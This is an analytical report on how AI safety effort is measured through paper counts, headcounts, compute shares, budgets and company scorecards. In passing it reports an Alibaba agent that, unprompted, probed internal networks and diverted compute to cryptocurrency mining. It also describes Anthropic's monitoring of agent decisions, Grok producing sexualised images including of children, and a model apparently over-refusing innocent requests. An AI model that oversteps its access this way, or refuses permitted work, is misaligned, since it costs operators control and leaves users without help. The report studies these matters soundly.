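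They also found that only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. But under the coding rules, neither catastrophic risk alone nor "harmful content" counts as harm to people. An abstract about preventing a pandemic could therefore be counted as not mentioning harm to people.

### Work that never reaches a conference

Some of the missing research may be in workshops, preprints and company reports, which both counts leave out. Silva and Oduro also exclude the conferences' datasets-and-benchmarks tracks, where a researcher might well submit a new test for dangerous capabilities.

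Conferences are slow, which is one reason to avoid them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier. Many researchers post preprints or write for the online forum LessWrong instead. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff review papers before publication, and that people avoid projects they expect to be blocked.

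Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) collects papers and blog posts on preventing AI systems from having large unintended effects. It lists 22 pieces of work on control for one year, while Silva and Oduro found two conference papers on control in six years. Conference counts therefore probably miss most work on control, although some of the 22 pieces may reach a conference later.

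Developers' own tests are even less likely to appear at conferences. Companies publish them in system cards instead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that these cards seldom give good examples of the test material or full details of how testers drew out a model's abilities. Outsiders may therefore find this work harder to judge than a conference paper.

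System cards can also contain work on social harms that is missing from safety papers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has about 16 pages on chemical and biological tests and about three on a standard test for biased answers. Anthropic puts the bias test under "Safeguards and harmlessness", so at least one frontier developer treats bias as part of its safety testing.

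This only partly answers Silva and Oduro, who also object that 94% of safety papers rely on automated scores, while about 1% study people and 0.4% audit a system. A bias benchmark is another automated score. It can reveal stereotyped answers, but not what happens to Black job applicants or patients when an employer or hospital uses the model.

### How much of the growth comes from developers

The growth in conference papers is a weak measure of developers' safety effort, because companies write few of them. The Tracker's team searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for organisations. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, so its total varies by a factor of about 2.5 depending on how joint work is credited.

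Based on the affiliations the team found, these companies contributed to at most 232 papers, or about 10%, assuming no paper had authors from two of them. The team estimates that it missed around a tenth of affiliations, which would raise the figure to 11%.

The share of safety papers linked to any safety organisation or funder that the Tracker follows also fell, from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers without such links. A company that cited the 13-fold or 25-fold increase as evidence of its own commitment would be taking credit mainly for work done in universities and elsewhere.

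## Counting staff, money and computing power

Counts of staff, money and computing power include work that companies never publish, so they measure safety effort more directly than counts of papers do. They also depend more on how safety is defined. In a count of papers, a harm-inclusive definition mainly adds research on bias, privacy and misinformation. In a count of staff, it also adds content moderators, child-protection specialists, privacy engineers and the product-policy staff who write the rules for users. These people may be numerous, but they publish little.

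### One company under three boundaries

Suppose the invented developer's 200 researchers belong to a company of 1,000 employees. Every headcount in the table is invented.

| Work | Staff | Catastrophic-risk-focused | Harm-inclusive | Harm-inclusive plus product quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for help with biological weapons | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Keeping AI agents under human control | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
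| Protecting model weights from theft | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Research on bias | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Research on leaks of personal data | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Content moderation | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Child protection | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Privacy engineering | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Product policy | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Reducing errors in a coding assistant | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Testing product quality | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
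| Making models more capable | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales, administration and everything else | 610 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of 1,000 employees | | 3% | 18% | 25% |

Among researchers alone, the wider definition doubles the share of people counted as working on safety, from 10% to 20%. Across the whole company, it makes the share six times as large, because 130 of the 150 people it adds are not researchers. If each researcher published one paper a year and nobody else published anything, a count of papers would show only the doubling.

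Even the narrow share is uncertain. It could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, depending on how many of the 70 moderators work on filters for weapons instructions. Companies also often hire moderators through outside firms, which affects the count. If 60 of the 70 moderators worked for a contractor, the company would have 940 employees and its harm-inclusive share would be about 13%, but its narrow share would hardly change.

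### What developers disclose about staff

In its 2026 questionnaire for the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each team that focuses mainly on technical safety research. It asked them to count each person once, by primary team, and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as filters and jailbreak prevention, from longer-term research such as interpretability.

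Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not respond. Of the other five, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+" technical staff in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without numbers. Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, its frontier red team and safeguards, "and more". Meta named two teams. The published answers to this question include none from Google DeepMind.

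*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies also took part in the previous edition, though companies can evidently take part without disclosing a headcount.

Even full answers would have been hard to use for a count that includes work on social harms. The institute's examples of technical safety research include dangerous-capability tests and AI control but nothing on bias or privacy, and the question excludes policy staff and most moderators. A company could have answered in full and still had hundreds of people working on social harms whom the survey did not record.

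The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count safety staff from outside the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) calls her result "a rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives her total as roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

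Mentat points out that the count lacks a definition of what it measures, and this could matter more than any miscounting. Suppose the four companies also employed 1,000 (an invented number) moderators, child-protection specialists and privacy engineers whom Olson left out. Including them would raise the share from 3.4% to 12.5%. Google DeepMind is especially hard to count because other parts of Google may do much of the work on abuse and privacy for its products. Those people could be missing from both the safety count and the total.

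The 3.4% figure is a useful sign that full-time safety staff are probably a small minority at these companies. It is too imprecise to use for ranking the companies or as a baseline for measuring change.

Outsiders may be able to make better estimates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes a database with figures on companies' staff, which could supply the total headcount, and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers could sort the postings by the kind of harm each job addresses. But a posting shows only that a company wanted to hire someone, and one posting may cover several jobs.

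### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Few companies have made so specific a promise about safety resources, but it covered only a very narrow part of AI safety.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that its computing budget never came close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its own figure.

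It is hard to say exactly how far 1–2% falls short of the promised 20% without knowing which total it is a percentage of, because the total kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power triples each year. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it pledges 20% and 300 units the next year, the 20 units it pledged are less than 7% of the new total. If it interprets the pledge as 20 units spread evenly over four years, it has to provide only 5 units a year, which is less than 2% of the second year's total. The refused requests are better evidence that OpenAI fell short.

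Quartz reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after team leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Fortune (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. A count based on team names would have dropped to zero that month, although some of the researchers presumably continued similar work.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own estimate, its new safety monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the overhead comes on top of the work that OpenAI monitors, monitoring uses 20 of every 120 units of computing power, or about 17% of the total. This computing power goes to the ongoing monitoring of present systems, whereas the 20% that OpenAI pledged in 2023 was for research into controlling future ones.

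### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures of AI development, including how computing power is allocated. Anthropic has published the share that goes to safety work, which was about 6% of its research and development computing power from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

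The company chose this measure because it considers computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chip use is logged, but nobody can inspect how a researcher divided her attention.

A computing share can still badly understate safety effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that the share doesn't directly represent its overall commitment, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. A team that writes tests with virologists, for example, may need many hours of expert work but few chips. The share of research staff working on safety could therefore be much larger than 6%, and comparing the 6% with Olson's 3.4% can't show that Anthropic does better than average.

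The share also depends on the total used. Anthropic divided by its research and development computing power, which excludes the chips that serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that devotes 66% of its computing power to making models more capable. If research and development took about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing power, the 6% for safety would be 4% of the company's total. The figure also covers only one week, so a big training run that happened to start on 13 July would have lowered the share without any cut to safety work.

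Monitoring is probably the most important borderline case for computing power. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. Monitoring helps prevent loss of control, so it could count as safety even under the narrow definition, but a company might classify it as part of running agents instead. If Anthropic's monitoring overhead is anything like OpenAI's estimate, that choice could change the total more than including or excluding bias tests.

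The definition will matter more if governments or companies adopt minimum shares for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to reserve a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety research. In Gan's economic model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a milder starting assumption.

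These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions, including that the chips are used for safety research that produces knowledge to make advanced AI less dangerous. Under a loosely worded rule, a developer could meet its minimum by running spam filters, which would bring none of that benefit. Spam filters and bias tests may deserve their own minimum, but a rule meant to reduce catastrophic risk needs a narrow definition of safety.

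### Money

No frontier developer appears to have published a safety budget. The most likely place to find one was the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. On the opening pages, Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety, but it gives no figure there for safety staff, spending or computing power.

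In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws ten main takeaways from a close reading of the prospectus. They include roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power and $131 billion on hand, but no safety budget. He thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Prospectuses are long and companies amend them, so anyone claiming that Anthropic discloses no safety spending should search the final version first.

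The 6% applies only to research and development, so a budget calculated from it depends on how much of the spending went there. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The budget would be about $600 million if all of that went to research and development, and about $400 million if two-thirds did. Both figures also assume that one week in July represents the whole quarter, and they leave out salaries, which may be the larger cost for research that uses few chips.

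OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute a much larger figure, an initial $25 billion commitment by its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, to curing disease and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. Resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, so part of the money would count as safety spending under either a wide or a narrow definition. But OpenAI didn't say in its answer how much would go to medicine, and the foundation's spending isn't the developer's own.

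### Three ways to raise a share

A company can report more safety effort without doing more. The table applies three methods to the invented developer.

| Change | Share before | Share after | Sign in the published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the definition to include social harms | 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% | 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18% | Safety staff increase sixfold while the company stays the same size |
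| Rename the 50 product-quality testers "safety assurance" | 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18% | 230 ÷ 1,000 = 23% | Another department loses as many people as safety gains |
| Divide by research staff instead of all employees | 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | The share rises while the number of safety staff falls |

A company may widen its definition in good faith because it has decided that bias is a safety matter, and many governments would agree. The test of good faith is whether it also publishes the new year's figure under the old definition, which here would still be 3%.

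Relabelling is harder to detect because the written definition and the total both stay the same. Readers need a list of teams for both years, which companies rarely publish. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address the reverse problem. They want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, which would give companies a reason to call that work something else. They classify doubtful cases as "capabilities" because they consider missing such work worse than including too much.

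Someone counting safety effort can borrow Westover and Sheffield's rule of leaving doubtful work out of the safety total. They also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on chips, but in a headcount it could leave out many of the people who design tests, interview experts or study how models behave.

Changing the denominator can also be reasonable. For a question about research priorities, the right total is research staff. The numerator must then count only research staff too, so the last row of the table leaves out the 10 people who protect model weights. Dividing all 30 by 200 would give 15%, but that would wrongly count those 10 as research staff.

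The company can also combine the three methods. If it widens its definition, renames its testers and leaves the 610 people in sales, administration and other work out of the total, it can raise its reported share of safety staff from 3% to 59% (230 ÷ 390) without hiring anyone.

When a company grows quickly, the share it spends on safety can fall even as the amount rises. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power quadruples each year. If a company quadruples its total spending and triples its safety spending, a 6% safety share falls to 4.5%. Readers could mistake that for a cut, so it helps to publish the absolute amount along with the percentage.

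### What to state beside a figure

A reader can interpret a share if the report also gives the definition of safety used, the work it excludes, the total, and the share under the other definition. For the invented developer, two sentences would be enough, such as "Of the company's 1,000 employees, 30 (3%) work on safety, counting only work on loss of control and on misuse or accidents that could cause mass casualties. This excludes 150 people who work on bias, privacy, content moderation, child protection and product policy; with them, the share is 18%."

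The list of excluded work is useful even alongside a stated definition, because two people can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether it covers moderators. If the list names moderators and gives their number, a reader who would include them can add them to the total.

When a result isn't available under both the wide and narrow definitions, the person counting should say so. Olson's estimate would read: "About 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four developers worked full-time on safety in March 2026, according to an outside estimate that doesn't define safety. The share under either definition is therefore unknown."

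## Company scorecards that mix present harms and catastrophic risk

Someone who wants to know how seriously a company takes safety may rely on a published grade instead of looking up the share of staff or computing it devotes to safety. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Its overall grade averages one set of marks for present harms with others for catastrophic risk, so it raises the same problem as a single total for safety staff.

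### How the Index produces a grade

The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities
- Current Harms (9)
- Safety Frameworks (4)
- Existential Safety (4)
- Governance and Accountability (4), such as protection for whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10)

The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside reviewers then gave each company letter grades, but only in the domains they knew best. The indicators have no scores or fixed weights, so each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered.

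The institute converted the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them in each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Current Harms and Existential Safety therefore each count for a sixth of the overall score, although they have nine and four indicators respectively.

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or split between B and D. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. These views may make the Existential Safety grades harsher, but they are less likely to change which company ranks first.

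### What the two domains contain

The "Current Harms" domain covers more than social harms. Of its nine indicators, four are sets of benchmarks, and three cover watermarking, user privacy and protection against fine-tuning (further training that can remove a model's safeguards). The other two, on major safety incidents and military use, are new in 2026.

The domain covers present harms of any size, so some of its contents concern catastrophic risk. One benchmark measures whether models refuse hazardous expert-level virology questions, and protection against fine-tuning helps keep such refusals in place. Among the incidents, the Future of Life Institute lists an Alibaba agent that, during training and without instructions, probed internal networks and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, which is relevant to anyone counting work on loss of control. Under military use, the institute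 cites press reports that Anthropic's Claude may have been involved in targeting an Iranian school, where a strike killed 175–180 people, mostly girls. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied Claude's involvement.

Existential Safety covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. The research indicator counts only work relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability and dangerous-capability tests. For the period from 2023 to May 2026, it counts 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba and none from the other four companies.

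Papers on bias don't count toward that tally, and they wouldn't clearly help a company under Current Harms either, because that domain has no indicator for research. So companies get credit in the Index for working on catastrophic risks, but their grades on social harms depend mainly on results. A company's grades in the two domains therefore don't show which kind of risk it works on more.

Risk Assessment is more useful for measuring effort because it covers tests that companies have run rather than only promised. Most are tests for dangerous capabilities. One reviewer objected to this "overly narrow definition" and thought the prevailing focus was disconnected from real risks, including deaths.

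### The order in each domain

The table gives each company's rank and grade when one domain is used alone. Companies with the same letter share a range of ranks.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.66) | 1–3 (C+) | 1 (B-) | 1 (B-) | 1–2 (D+) | 1 (B) | 1 (B+) |
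| OpenAI | 2 (2.28) | 1–3 (C+) | 2–3 (C) | 2 (C+) | 1–2 (D+) | 2 (C) | 2–3 (B-) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.01) | 1–3 (C+) | 2–3 (C) | 3 (C) | 3 (D) | 3 (C-) | 2–3 (B-) |
| Meta | 4 (1.32) | 4 (D+) | 6–7 (D-) | 4 (C-) | 4–9 (F) | 4 (D+) | 4 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 5 (0.88) | 6–9 (F) | 4–5 (C-) | 6–7 (D-) | 4–9 (F) | 6–9 (F) | 5–7 (D) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 (0.87) | 6–9 (F) | 4–5 (C-) | 6–7 (D-) | 4–9 (F) | 5 (D-) | 5–7 (D) |
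| xAI | 7 (0.65) | 5 (D-) | 8–9 (F) | 5 (D) | 4–9 (F) | 6–9 (F) | 5–7 (D) |
| DeepSeek | 8 (0.47) | 6–9 (F) | 6–7 (D-) | 8–9 (F) | 4–9 (F) | 6–9 (F) | 8–9 (D-) |
| Mistral | 9 (0.33) | 6–9 (F) | 8–9 (F) | 8–9 (F) | 4–9 (F) | 6–9 (F) | 8–9 (D-) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in every domain, so using a wide or narrow definition of safety changes the order only among the companies below them. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are ahead of Meta on Current Harms, but Meta is ahead of both overall. All three fail Existential Safety, so they can't be ranked by letter grade in that domain.

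### Calculating from rounded letters

Averaging the six published letter grades doesn't reproduce the overall scores. Z.ai's grades average 0.57 and Alibaba Cloud's average 0.68, but their published scores are 0.88 and 0.87, which puts Z.ai slightly ahead. Every company's published score is between 0.06 and 0.31 higher than its letter average, so the institute evidently rounds letter grades down. An F can therefore represent any score from 0 to just under 0.7. The six companies that failed Existential Safety may differ quite a lot, and reviewers credited Meta with starting to engage with frontier risks.

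The exact overall scores still allow a rough calculation of what happens without one domain:

score without a domain = (6 × overall score − domain score) ÷ 5

Without the Current Harms grade, Meta would score about 1.4 and stay fourth. Z.ai would score between 0.66 and 0.72, Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70, and xAI between 0.64 and 0.78. Because these ranges overlap, xAI could stay seventh or rise as high as fifth. Its failing grade on Current Harms partly reflects its Grok model's mass production of sexualised images, including some of children. A definition of safety focused on catastrophic risk would leave out this harm.

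For Z.ai to overtake Meta, the weight of Current Harms would have to rise from 17% of the total to somewhere between 38% and 49%, assuming the other five domains kept equal weights. Meta's overall lead over Z.ai is therefore fairly safe, but Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is practically a tie.

### What lies behind the Current Harms grades

Meta's D- is partly due to missing data, as the Future of Life Institute had no results for Meta's model on any of the four sets of benchmarks. One reviewer also cited a New Mexico jury's $375 million finding that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. Meta had asked the court in that case to bar any mention of AI chatbots, so the grade seems to include conduct that has little to do with AI.

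Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download. The complaint is reasonable on fine-tuning, because outsiders can remove the safeguards from such a model. But on the privacy indicator, companies get credit for releasing weights, since customers can run an open model on their own computers. Z.ai also releases its frontier weights and got a C-, so openness alone can't explain Mistral's F. Mistral's model did badly on the benchmarks too.

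The institute accepts that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents "likely understates the true scope of harm". It lists self-harm, weaker independent thinking, effects on education, concentrated power and environmental damage among the harms that benchmarks miss. Many of these are hard to measure or to attribute to one company. The institute advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor and plans to cover more of these harms in later editions.

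The two new indicators were a step in that direction, but they complicate comparisons over time. xAI's overall grade fell from D in the previous edition to F. The Grok images were a new harm, and the Index had also added an indicator for recording such incidents. Without the reviewers' individual grades, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from the images and how much from the new indicator.

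### Scorecards limited to catastrophic risk

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates developers' frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

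Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that 0% on this scale means a framework doesn't mention a practice at all. The scores therefore measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that these may not reflect what companies actually do, and that they assessed whether commitments exist, not how good they are. A company could raise its score by rewriting a document without running another test, or score badly despite extensive testing because it had written little down.

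Cohere's framework is unusual in covering discrimination in ordinary use. A rating system built around catastrophic risk is unlikely to give credit for that, which may have contributed to Cohere's last-place score of 8%, though vague commitments could produce the same result. The score does not measure Cohere's work on bias.

AI Lab Watch, by Stein-Perlman (2025), is closer to a measure of effort because it tracks what companies are doing as well as what they promise. He chose its criteria based on his concern about existential catastrophe. In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 26% in the planning category, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0%. The AI Safety Index puts Anthropic ahead of Google DeepMind on Existential Safety, so two scorecards concerned with extreme risk can still rank companies differently. They cover different dates and activities.

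The percentages are hard to interpret. After Stein-Perlman presented the current version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean. One of the site's designers defended the numbers as a way to organise a huge amount of text. They do not measure shares of staff or spending. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are now useful only as a historical record.

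These scorecards aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for Safety Frameworks, and it based its list of research publications on Stein-Perlman's. If all three favour the same company, that is weaker support than three separate investigations would provide. The institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 percentages may be out of date.

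### HELM Safety and the effect of one bias test

HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University, covers a much wider list of hazards: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It scores how models respond to test prompts, and the best score is 1. The table uses results that the Future of Life Institute retrieved on 31 May 2026, and some of these companies have released newer models since. The last column leaves out BBQ, the test for social discrimination.

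| Model | Published average | Average without the bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Z.ai GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Removing one test moves Z.ai from sixth place to last. Its model scored perfectly on bias but only 0.46 on a test of whether a model can be both helpful and harmless, perhaps because it refuses too many innocent requests.

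Gemini's published average of 0.87 appears to already exclude its bias test score of 0.00, which would lower the average to 0.70. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions should score above zero, so the scoring software most likely couldn't read Gemini's answers. On the fairness part of TrustLLM, another set of benchmarks in the Index, Gemini scored highest of the eight models. A single bias benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how biased a model is, and even weaker evidence of how hard its developer worked to reduce bias.

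Even without the bias test, HELM Safety mostly covers harms far less severe than catastrophe, so it can't replace a measure focused on catastrophic risk. A good result also doesn't show how much work the developer did to achieve it. Alibaba has the highest average in the table, but the Index lists only four Alibaba publications on extreme risks and gives the company an F for Risk Assessment. Its score could come from a large safety team, or from a small one that was good at training the model to refuse.
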